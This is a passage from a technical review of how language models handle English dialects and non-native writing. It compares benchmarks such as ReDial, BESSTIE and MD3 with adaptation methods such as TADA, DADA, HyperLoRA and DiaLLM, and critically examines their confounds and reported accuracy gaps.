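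Lin and colleagues also compared the effects of typos and AAVE on the same problems. They added typos to the Standard English versions by replacing, deleting and inserting characters and words, until the text had higher perplexity than the AAVE versions. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, and for Llama-3.1-70B it was 9.4 on the original Standard English and 17.5 on AAVE. At similar perplexities, Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-3-Medium did worse on AAVE than on text with typos. Unfamiliarity therefore doesn't fully explain why these models do worse on AAVE than on Standard English, and a model that copes with typos may still struggle with AAVE. The researchers didn't fine-tune any models, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on typos would narrow the gap.

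### Prompts from native and non-native writers

Reusens, Borchert and colleagues collected 12,519 prompts from 124 native and non-native speakers of English for *Native Design Bias* (2024). They took about 100 items from each of ten datasets. The speakers saw a task and the answer the model should give, and wrote the missing text. Each item has almost 13 versions on average, all with the same intended answer. Because the speakers chose their own words, the versions can differ in content as well as in language.

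The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and Qwen1.5 7B. They ran each prompt both with no information about its writer and with an instruction to respond as if the writer were a native or a non-native speaker. This description of the writer was correct in some runs and incorrect in others, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the writing from that of the stated identity. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on tasks with an objectively correct answer, first for native writers and then for non-native writers.

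| Model | No information | Writer described as native | Writer described as non-native |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 82% / 81% | 84% / 83% | 83% / 81% |
| GPT-4o | 94% / 93% | 94% / 93% | 94% / 93% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87% / 86% | 87% / 86% | 85% / 84% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 87% / 87% | 88% / 87% | 63% / 63% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 83% / 82% | 83% / 83% | 83% / 82% |

The difference within each cell shows the effect of the writing, and it is never more than 2 points. When the models had no information about the writer, this difference was statistically significant for GPT-4o, Sonnet and Qwen, although Sonnet's rounded scores are equal. GPT-4o's gap was slightly larger (95% against 93%) when Reusens and colleagues compared everyone else with "Western" native speakers, defined as those who had learnt English from native speakers in countries such as the UK, the US, Australia or Canada.

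The difference between the last two columns is the effect of the stated identity. Sonnet lost about 25 points, regardless of who had written the prompt. It answered several questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian when told that the user was not a native speaker. Haiku started to explain its answers instead of giving only the option, and the automatic scoring counted any reply that mentioned both options as wrong. These losses reflect how the models adapted their replies, not an inability to understand second-language English.

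A model may also guess who is writing. When Reusens and colleagues asked the GPT models to guess, the models cited British spellings, grammatical errors and awkward phrases. The one-point gap found when no identity was stated could therefore come partly from how the models respond to the kind of person the writer seems to be. Having to guess also lowered the models' accuracy, with GPT-4o falling to 85% for native writers and 84% for the others.

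All five models did better for non-native writers when estimating the rating that a food review expresses, a task without an objectively correct answer. GPT-4o scored 84% for non-native writers and 77% for native writers. Its wrong estimates were too high about 60% of the time for native writers, compared with 50% for non-native writers and 70% for Western native speakers. Reusens and colleagues suggest a cultural difference. If some groups phrase a lukewarm opinion more positively than others, the gap reflects how people express opinions as well as their grammar.

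Models also seemed to favour non-native writers when generating text, but this may be because the measure compared each answer with the same model's answer to the original prompt in the dataset. In the paraphrasing task, non-native writers kept closer to the original sentences than native writers did, often only replacing words with synonyms. A prompt that resembles the original is likely to get a similar answer, whether or not that answer is better.

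Most of the writers rated their own English at C1 or C2, the two highest levels on the European scale. Reusens and colleagues also removed prompts from writers who had misunderstood the task. Beginners' questions would probably cause more errors than the prompts in this test did.

### Text that people had already written

For *BESSTIE* (2024), Srirag, Joshi and colleagues collected Google reviews of places in Australia, Britain and India, and comments from Reddit forums about the three countries. Native speakers labelled each text as positive or negative and as sarcastic or not. The researchers then trained nine models, from BERT to Qwen2.5-72B, and tested each on the variety it had been trained on.

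They report macro F-scores, which average the F1 scores of the two classes. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Task | Australian | British | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Sentiment, Reddit | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Sarcasm, Reddit | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

Srirag and colleagues conclude that models handle Indian English worse than the other two varieties. But the texts are not parallel, so the gap could also come from differences in topic, label frequency and difficulty.

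Label balance alone can produce such a gap. Sarcasm makes up 42% of the Australian comments, 22% of the British and 13% of the Indian ones. A hypothetical model that recognised 60% of sarcastic comments and wrongly flagged 20% of the others in every variety would have F-scores of 0.70, 0.68 and 0.63 respectively. It would appear to be 7 points worse on Indian than on Australian English, although its detection rates were the same for both. The reported gap between these two varieties on this task is 6 points.

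Differences in difficulty can have the same result. Suppose a model is right about 95% of plain reviews and 65% of mixed ones in either variety. If 80% of the Australian reviews were plain but only 40% of the Indian ones, it would score 89% on the Australian set and 77% on the Indian set. The real sets differ in ways that could affect difficulty. Indian comments average 27 words, compared with 52 for Australian ones, and *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (2024) found that models generally do better on longer reviews. The Indian comments come partly from a forum for Bollywood gossip, while two of the three Australian forums are about politics and the city of Melbourne. Some of the Indian comments also mix English with other languages. Many people in India write this way, but it is a different problem for a model from Indian English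 grammar.

The 30-point gap on Google reviews is especially hard to attribute to the variety of English. In a preliminary test, the small model DistilBERT predicted whether a review had two or four stars, and scored 0.79 on Australian, 0.81 on British and 0.76 on Indian reviews. The later averages also include models whose training probably went wrong. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 0.45 on the reviews, while Mistral-Small, a much smaller model, averaged 0.91.

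Many of the texts may contain few features of their variety. When an Indian and a British annotator tried to identify the variety of 300 texts, their agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed most often on Indian English.

Conversations offer somewhat more control. *MD3* (2023) is a collection of recorded guessing games between speakers in India, Nigeria and the United States. In one type of game, a speaker has to get a partner to guess a word without saying any of the related words on a list. For *Evaluating Dialect Robustness of Language Models via Conversation Understanding*, Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi (2024) hid the target word in transcripts of US and Indian games and had models supply it or pick it from a set of candidates.

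The game gives every pair the same kind of task, but their clues differ. One speaker might describe a bat through cricket and another through baseball, and a model that handles baseball clues better would do better on the second conversation whatever the grammar. To help separate the effects of subject matter and grammar, the study also includes conversations converted from one variety towards the other. According to Tran and colleagues, who summarise its results, models consistently did worse on Indian English.

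### Simulated and speaker-written text compared

Three of ReDial's source tests also appear in benchmarks of simulated AAVE. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, from Standard English to AAVE, first with a direct prompt and then with step-by-step reasoning. The EnDive column comes from Gupta and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions.

| Test | Simulated (EnDive), DeepSeek-v3 | Speakers (ReDial), GPT-4o | Speakers (ReDial), Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
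|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | −28.6 / −6.2 | +1.3 / −3.3 | −2.7 / −1.3 |
| FOLIO (logic) | −11.3 / −10.6 | −6.8 / −1.2 | −1.9 / −3.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | −0.6 / +12.2 | +0.7 / +2.0 | +0.7 / −0.7 |

On MBPP, AAVE made little difference to these models' scores, except for the gain of 12 points, which probably reflects a faulty Standard English run. On GSM8K, the speakers' versions caused much smaller losses than EnDive's and slightly larger ones than Trans-EnV's. ReDial has only 150 GSM8K problems, so a loss of 2.7 points means four more wrong answers. Since EnDive's problems were much more heavily rewritten than Trans-EnV's, the amount of rewriting may matter more here than whether a person or a program did it.

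The results also depend on the model. GPT-3.5 lost 30 points on the speakers' GSM8K problems with either prompt. Llama-3.1-70B gained 24 points with the direct prompt, but its 68% score on the Standard English version was suspiciously low.

Lin and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by applying Multi-VALUE's rules to ReDial's Standard English problems. They tested five models and gradually increased the share of possible AAVE features that the program inserted. Scores generally fell as this share rose. Even when the program inserted every feature it could, four of the models lost much less than they did on the speakers' versions. The fifth, Phi-3-Mini, lost more on the program's versions. The results for the other four conflict with Ziems and colleagues' argument that models should do at least as well for real speakers as on automatic rewrites.

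The speakers' versions differ from the program's in several ways that could explain this. Speakers changed phrases as well as grammar, for example by asking a model to "wrap" its answer "up" in tags instead of encoding it. The items that best distinguished their versions from the originals were the apostrophe and the words "up", "in", "gon" and "gotta". GPT-4o tended to do worse on problems with more of these items (a correlation of about 0.32 in size), and the link was slightly weaker for 12 well-known AAVE forms (0.26). Both correlations are weak, and several of the distinguishing items are common in any informal writing. Because ReDial has no informal version in Standard English, it can't show how much of the loss comes from AAVE and how much from a casual tone.

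Speakers who are asked to write in AAVE may also use more of its features than they would when typing a question to a chatbot. The 11 writers who gave personal details were all between 23 and 35 and had university degrees, so their style may not be typical. The planning problems have the largest effect on any comparison of total losses for GPT-4o. On the rest of ReDial, it lost 2.9 points, which is not far from the 1.9 points that Pan and colleagues measured for GPT-4o-mini on the BoolQ questions that Multi-VALUE's AAVE rules had changed.

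Human rewriting doesn't always cause large losses either. In the Vietnamese study by Tran and colleagues, GPT-4o lost about 1 point on average over the six dialect groups. Human rewriters also make mistakes. Reviewers in that study judged that 6.5% of the rewrites did not preserve the meaning.

The tests of Indian English cover different tasks, so their results can only be compared roughly. RoBERTa lost 5.7 points of F1 on Multi-VALUE's conversational questions, and GPT-4o-mini lost 2.3 points on BoolQ. DistilBERT's scores on Indian reviews were 3 to 5 points below those on the other two varieties, while the averages in *BESSTIE* show gaps of up to 30 points. Scores were lower on Indian English in all four cases, but the largest gap comes from the comparison with the fewest controls.

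Results on simulated and speaker-written text differ most for L2 English. On Trans-EnV's simulated intermediate English, GPT-4o-mini lost 12.5 points on science questions and 17.6 on arithmetic, whereas the prompts that Reusens and colleagues collected from non-native speakers lowered accuracy by about a point. Proficiency probably explains part of this gap, because most of their writers had advanced English. The tasks also differ, and a missing subject is more likely to make an arithmetic problem unsolvable than to obscure a simple classification. But Trans-EnV's damaged items probably account for much of the gap, since people who know what answer a prompt should lead to are less likely to omit the information needed to reach it. Jayanthi and Pratapa's translation tests are consistent with this, since the models handled learners' real inflection errors much better than those introduced by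 an adversarial attack.

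## Adapting models to varieties and the cost on Standard English

Developers can train a model on the varieties themselves instead of relying on robustness to artificial changes. In 2023, three methods that add small modules to a model raised scores on simulated varieties by up to 4 points. None showed a loss on Standard English, but only one was properly tested for it. A 2026 study retrained three whole models on text from 18 varieties, and after general instruction tuning all three scored lower on Standard English than before. The study had no control trained on the same amount of Standard English, so the varieties may not be the cause.

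### One module per variety

An adapter is a small network that developers insert between the layers of a trained model. They train only the adapter, so they can remove it later and get the original model back. Held, Ziems and Yang (2023), in *TADA*, trained one adapter per variety and used it for many tasks:

1. Take 1,000 example sentences from dictionaries and rewrite them with Multi-VALUE's rules for the variety.
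2. Run the original sentences through the unmodified model and keep the resulting vectors.
3. Run the rewritten sentences through the model with the adapter, and train the adapter to bring their vectors close to the stored ones.
4. Put the finished adapter in front of a second adapter, which has learnt a task from Standard English examples.

Closeness has two parts. The first is the distance between the vectors that summarise the original sentence and its rewritten version, which training reduces. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1.3, 0.6) are 0.5 apart. The second uses a critic, a network trained to tell the two kinds of sentence apart while the adapter is trained to make them harder to distinguish. Removing the critic lowered the average score on AAVE only from 77.5 to 77.2, but without the distance, training failed and the average was 32.6.

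TADA needs a new adapter for each variety. *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (Xiao, Held and colleagues, 2023) introduced HyperLoRA, which avoids this. Its main part is a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights for another network. The hypernetwork takes a list of the variety's grammatical features, each scored from 0 to 1 for how common it is according to eWAVE, and produces a set of LoRA weights for the language model. Xiao and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on four varieties and then gave it the feature list of a fifth, without any text in that variety.

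The training goal resembles TADA's, but it compares the vectors of all the words. Xiao and colleagues estimated the total distance the vectors of the rewritten text would have to move to match those of the original.

Both teams tested RoBERTa on seven GLUE tasks that Multi-VALUE had rewritten. The table gives average scores.

| Test text | Before TADA | With TADA | Before HyperLoRA | With HyperLoRA |
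|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 83.5 | 83.5 | – | – |
| AAVE | 74.7 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 74.7 |
| Chicano English | – | – | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Indian English | 74.4 | 74.7 | 74.5 | 74.8 |
| Nigerian English | 76.3 | 76.7 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| Singapore English | 70.9 | 74.8 | 72.1 | 72.5 |

The largest gains come mainly from one task, CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. Its score is a correlation, where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. TADA raised it from 14.1 to 29.5 on AAVE and from −0.4 to 20.3 on Singapore English. These increases account for 2.2 of the 2.8 points gained on average on AAVE and 3.0 of the 3.9 on Singapore English. On the other six tasks, the average gain was under a point for AAVE and a little over a point for Singapore English. CoLA is also an awkward test here, because whether a sentence is grammatical depends on the variety.

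HyperLoRA's gains are smaller still. Of 35 comparisons between the adapted and the original model, three showed a statistically significant gain and none showed a significant loss. But the feature lists seem to help. When Xiao and colleagues trained a single LoRA module on the four varieties without a hypernetwork, the average on Singapore English was 71.3, lower than with no adaptation.

TADA's score on every Standard English task is identical with and without the adapter, apart from an obvious misprint for CoLA. An adapter that alters a model's vectors would almost certainly change a few answers, so Held and colleagues probably switched it off for Standard English, and the unchanged average doesn't show that the adapter is harmless there. If so, writers of Standard English lose nothing as long as the system recognises their variety, which was hard even for the annotators in the *BESSTIE*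 study. The effect on accuracy when the adapter is applied to their text by mistake is unknown. Xiao and colleagues' main results include no scores on Standard English.

### One module per grammatical feature

Liu, Held and Yang (2023), in *DADA*, designed a system that doesn't have to identify the variety. It has nearly 200 adapters, one for each grammatical feature:

1. Apply one Multi-VALUE rule to the training examples of MNLI, the inference task, and keep the examples that change. The rule for double negatives turns "He doesn't have a camera" into "He don't have no camera".
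2. Train an adapter on those examples, inside a model that has already learnt the task in Standard English. Repeat for every rule.
3. Add a fusion layer that decides how much each adapter contributes to the result, and train it on text to which all the rules have been applied.
4. Include a "null" adapter that changes nothing, for Standard English input.

The fusion layer scores how relevant each adapter is to the current input. It then gives adapter i the weight

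wᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ).

If three adapters score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 79% of the weight and the others about 11% each. In an AAVE version of the system, the adapters with the most weight tended to match the features in the sentence, at least in the model's lower layers.

The table compares DADA's accuracy on MNLI with that of the original RoBERTa model and of the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed-variety text.

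| Model | Standard | Appalachian | Chicano | AAVE | Indian | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.6% | 83.7% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 82.0% | 80.6% |
| Fine-tuned on all varieties | 86.7% | 85.7% | 86.3% | 84.4% | 85.1% | 85.0% |
| DADA | 87.2% | 86.0% | 86.7% | 85.5% | 85.4% | 84.6% |

With all its adapters in place, DADA gained an average of 2.6 points on the five varieties and 0.6 on Standard English. This is the best evidence from 2023 that adapting a model to varieties need not lower its accuracy on Standard English. But most of the gain on the varieties comes from the training text, since ordinary fine-tuning gained 2.3 points on them. DADA also increases the model's size from 125 million to 316 million parameters. Removing the null adapter lowered accuracy on Standard English by only 0.08 points.

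A separate experiment on AAVE did find a small trade-off. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on Standard English examples alone, it scored 83.4% on AAVE and 86.2% on Standard English. Fine-tuning on both varieties together raised the AAVE score to 84.8% but lowered the Standard English score to 85.6%. Fine-tuning on Standard English first and AAVE afterwards gave the highest scores on both, with 86.2% on AAVE and 87.4% on Standard English.

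That last model had an extra stage of training, and Liu and colleagues report no control model given the same extra training on unaltered text. The benefit of longer training may therefore be masking a drop in performance on Standard English, as it may in Tan and colleagues' inflection experiments.

### The limits of rule-made training text

TADA, HyperLoRA and DADA are all trained and tested on text produced by the program Multi-VALUE. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning patterns specific to the program, and may not carry over to text written by speakers. In Lin and colleagues' study, most models did worse on speakers' versions than on Multi-VALUE's. Held and colleagues point out that the 1,000 sentences TADA needs are few enough for speakers to write by hand, but used Multi-VALUE instead.

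Srirag, Joshi and Eisenstein (2024), in *Predicting the Target Word of Game-playing Conversations using a Low-Rank Dialect Adapter*, used speakers' own words, taken from transcripts of the *MD3* guessing games. Their adapter helps a model guess the hidden word in each game. In tests with Mistral and Gemma models, it narrowed the gap between Indian and US games by 25% on accuracy and by 12% on the similarity of the guess to the right word. The gain may not all come from grammar, because an adapter can also learn what Indian players tend to talk about.

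Newer adapters are more flexible. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) that uses LoRA and a mixture of experts to make models more robust to dialects. In a mixture of experts, a small network called a router selects which of several modules to use for each input, a role similar to that of DADA's fusion layer. Maheshwari and colleagues' method is for classifying text, not writing it.

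### Rewriting the input

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and convert the user's text to Standard English first. *DialUp! Modeling the Language Continuum by Adapting Models to Dialects* (2025), which is not specific to English, does this with small, automatically collected word lists. It reports considerable gains and finds that it helps to make function words, such as pronouns and prepositions, understandable to the model. Earlier work had often ignored these words.

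A language model can also do the rewriting, but when Lin and colleagues tested this, scores on AAVE remained below those on Standard English and answers tended to get longer. A separate rewriting program would add a delay to every message.

Rewriting can also do more harm than good. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in Standard English and 84% in another variety. If the rewriter produces perfect Standard English for 95% of the questions but ruins the other 5%, the score rises only to 85.5%. If it ruins more than about 7%, users are better off without it. Even people made mistakes at close to this rate (6.5%) in Tran and colleagues' Vietnamese study, although they were rewriting the standard variety into dialect. Standard English writers lose accuracy only if the system rewrites their text as well. If it ruins 1% of their questions, their score falls by 0.9 points.

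A rewriter might make predictable errors, such as replacing the habitual *be* of AAVE with *is*, and the model that answers the question would receive only the rewritten text.

In 2023, Liu and colleagues tried a simpler method, telling ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, that it was a native speaker of the dialect. Its average score on AAVE versions of GLUE tasks fell from 68.4 to 59.0, and it did worse on every task.

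### Retraining whole models on 18 varieties

In *DiaLLM*, Painter and colleagues changed all the weights of three open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B), whereas adapters leave most of a model unchanged. They continued the models' pretraining on the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing from many countries. The cleaned text contained about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from 18 varieties, including Indian, Nigerian, Jamaican and Singapore English. The collection also covers Britain, the United States and Canada, so some of the text is probably close to Standard English.

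Training on a corpus doesn't teach a model to follow instructions, so Painter and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions and answers that didn't target any variety of English. The table shows average scores at each stage on GLUE and on *VALUE*, its AAVE version. The last column shows the variety gap.

| Model | Stage | GLUE | VALUE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Original | 68.4 | 56.1 | 12.3 |
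| | After the 18 varieties | 59.1 | 50.3 | 8.8 |
| | After instruction tuning | 64.0 | 65.6 | −1.6 |
| Llama | Original | 52.9 | 43.2 | 9.7 |
| | After the 18 varieties | 46.6 | 38.8 | 7.8 |
| | After instruction tuning | 49.3 | 43.8 | 5.5 |
| Gemma | Original | 62.8 | 52.8 | 10.0 |
| | After the 18 varieties | 50.6 | 42.3 | 8.3 |
| | After instruction tuning | 50.8 | 43.7 | 7.1 |

Over both stages, Qwen lost 4.4 points on Standard English and gained 9.5 on AAVE. Llama lost 3.6 points on Standard English and gained only 0.6 on AAVE. Gemma lost 12.0 points on Standard English and 9.1 on AAVE. The variety gap shrank in all three models, but in Gemma it shrank only because the Standard English score fell more than the AAVE score.

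Training on the 18 varieties lowered both scores in every model. Qwen's large gain on AAVE came from the later instruction tuning, which used no dialect text. None of the corpus's 18 parts is a collection of AAVE, so *VALUE* tests whether training on other varieties helps with AAVE. The scores provide little evidence that this training helps.

Painter and colleagues do not report results for a model that continues its pretraining on 20 million tokens of Standard English, or for one that gets the instruction tuning without the extra pretraining. Both controls would help find the cause of the losses, which may have nothing to do with dialect. The corpus is mostly formal and semi-formal text, such as legal proceedings and academic writing, and training on any narrow collection can make a model forget other things.

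The training settings are another possible cause. Painter and colleagues report 64,000 updates with a batch size of 512. If that means 512 passages of a few hundred tokens each, the models went through the corpus hundreds of times. Gemma, which lost the most, was also the only model they deliberately started from an instruction-tuned version. The extra pretraining may have damaged its ability to follow instructions.

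The scores may also reflect how the models answer, not only how much they understand. Painter and colleagues gave the models the GLUE tasks as prompts, whereas the 2023 studies trained their models on each task. Most GLUE tasks have only two or three possible answers, so an average of 53 is not far above guessing. Instruction tuning can raise such a score by teaching a model to choose among the options it is given. This might explain why Qwen ended up with a higher score on AAVE than on the Standard English original, a result that better understanding of AAVE would not explain.

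Painter and colleagues also tested the models on the reviews and comments in *BESSTIE*, which speakers of Australian, British and Indian English wrote themselves. Here the extra pretraining on the 18 varieties did seem to help Qwen, whose score rose from 86.1 to 89.9 on sentiment and from 37.5 to 42.8 on sarcasm. After instruction tuning, the scores were 90.2 and 41.5. Llama ended 2.4 points lower on sentiment and about level on sarcasm, while Gemma lost 2.7 and 8.6 points.

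In a second set of experiments, Painter and colleagues replaced the ordinary answers in the instruction data with versions that Multi-VALUE had converted into a target variety. Each cell gives the GLUE score followed by the *VALUE* score.

| Model | Original | No target | Australian | Northern British | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 68.4 / 56.1 | 64.0 / 65.6 | 61.6 / 55.9 | 63.5 / 58.3 | 62.7 / 52.9 |
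| Llama | 52.9 / 43.2 | 49.3 / 43.8 | 46.3 / 45.4 | 54.1 / 45.7 | 54.3 / 48.3 |
| Gemma | 62.8 / 52.8 | 50.8 / 43.7 | 52.7 / 50.6 | 56.0 / 48.9 | 57.2 / 50.2 |

Llama adapted to Indian or Northern British English did better than the original model on both tests, so this kind of training doesn't always lower scores on Standard English. But Qwen lost most or all of its gain on AAVE. The reasons are hard to identify because the amount of training data also varied by dialect, from about 11,800 examples for Australian English to 18,400 for Indian English.

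### Understanding a variety and writing it

A model that understands a variety doesn't necessarily write in it. Painter and colleagues counted Indian English forms in the models' answers to casual questions, such as what makes a good breakfast. The forms were almost absent from the original models' answers and remained so after the models were trained on 20 million tokens from 18 varieties. They became common only after fine-tuning on converted answers. Painter and colleagues argue that speakers should be able to get replies in their own variety, though not everyone will want them.

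They then tried to strengthen the dialect in the answers with three alignment methods, which train a model to prefer some answers over others. DPO shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to prefer the dialect version to the standard one. GRPO and GSPO have the model write four answers to each prompt and reinforce those that earn a higher reward:

reward = 0.8 · dialect + 0.1 · meaning₁ + 0.1 · meaning₂.

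The two meaning terms measure how similar the answer is to a reference answer. The dialect term is ln(1 + Σ pᵢ), where pᵢ is a classifier's estimated probability that the answer contains feature i.

In the models without a target variety, this stage changed the GLUE and *VALUE* scores by less than 2 points, so benchmarks of understanding are of little use for measuring its effects. To judge the writing, Painter and colleagues had two people for each variety compare answers from different versions of Llama and pick the one that sounded more like the variety. The table leaves out ties.

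| Comparison | Indian | Northern British | Australian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose converted-answer tuning over ordinary tuning | 84% | 87% | 48% |
| Chose GRPO for the variety over GRPO with no target | 71% | 85% | 34% |
| Chose GRPO for the variety over converted-answer tuning alone | 55% | 38% | 46% |

Fine-tuning on converted answers worked for two of the three varieties, but GRPO added nothing that the judges could reliably notice, even though it produced the highest dialect rewards. In a separate count that didn't use the reward's classifier, dialect forms in Qwen's answers fell from 2.34 per 1,000 tokens before GRPO to 0.87 after it, averaged over the three varieties. GRPO had therefore raised the classifier's scores without making the model write more recognisable dialect. The human judgements are rough, since the two judges often disagreed, and for Australian English their agreement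 was barely above chance.

The published examples suggest why the writing can sound unnatural. One answer in Indian English begins "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating", and one in Northern British English describes decisions that "align with me core values". Both have a dialect form in otherwise formal chatbot prose. Multi-VALUE, which converted the training answers, makes the same kind of grammatical change without changing the tone.

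### Artificial noise and real dialects

None of the English studies described so far took a model made robust to typos or word substitutions and tested it on text written by speakers of a non-standard variety. The closest work is on other languages.

The training half of *DialUp* adds noise to a pretrained model's training data to help it handle dialects it has never seen. Unlike the adapters above, it needs no knowledge of the target dialects. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) tested a similar idea on German, Italian and Arabic by continuing to pretrain models on artificially perturbed text, then evaluating them on dialects without training them on dialect examples.

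Scores rose by an average of 3.0 points on the dialects and 0.79 points on the standard varieties. Of 45 dialect averages, each for one language, task and method, 43 improved. Results for single dialects were less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the gain lay entirely above zero in 116 of 160 comparisons, so in the other 44 the dialect may not have benefited.

These gains are relative to the original models, so they include any benefit of the extra training itself. Extra training alone should have raised scores on the standard varieties by a similar amount, but those scores rose only about a quarter as much, so roughly 2 of the 3 points seem to be specific to dialects. This is good evidence that training on artificial changes can help with real variation without lowering scores on the standard variety.

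It is less clear whether the result extends to English. Writers of German and Arabic dialects often spell words as they pronounce them, and noise that alters spellings may imitate this quite well. It is less good at imitating sentences like "The dog give the cat chase" or "Sue be singing", in which every word has its standard spelling. Lin and colleagues also found that two models did worse on AAVE than on comparable text with typos, which is another reason for caution.
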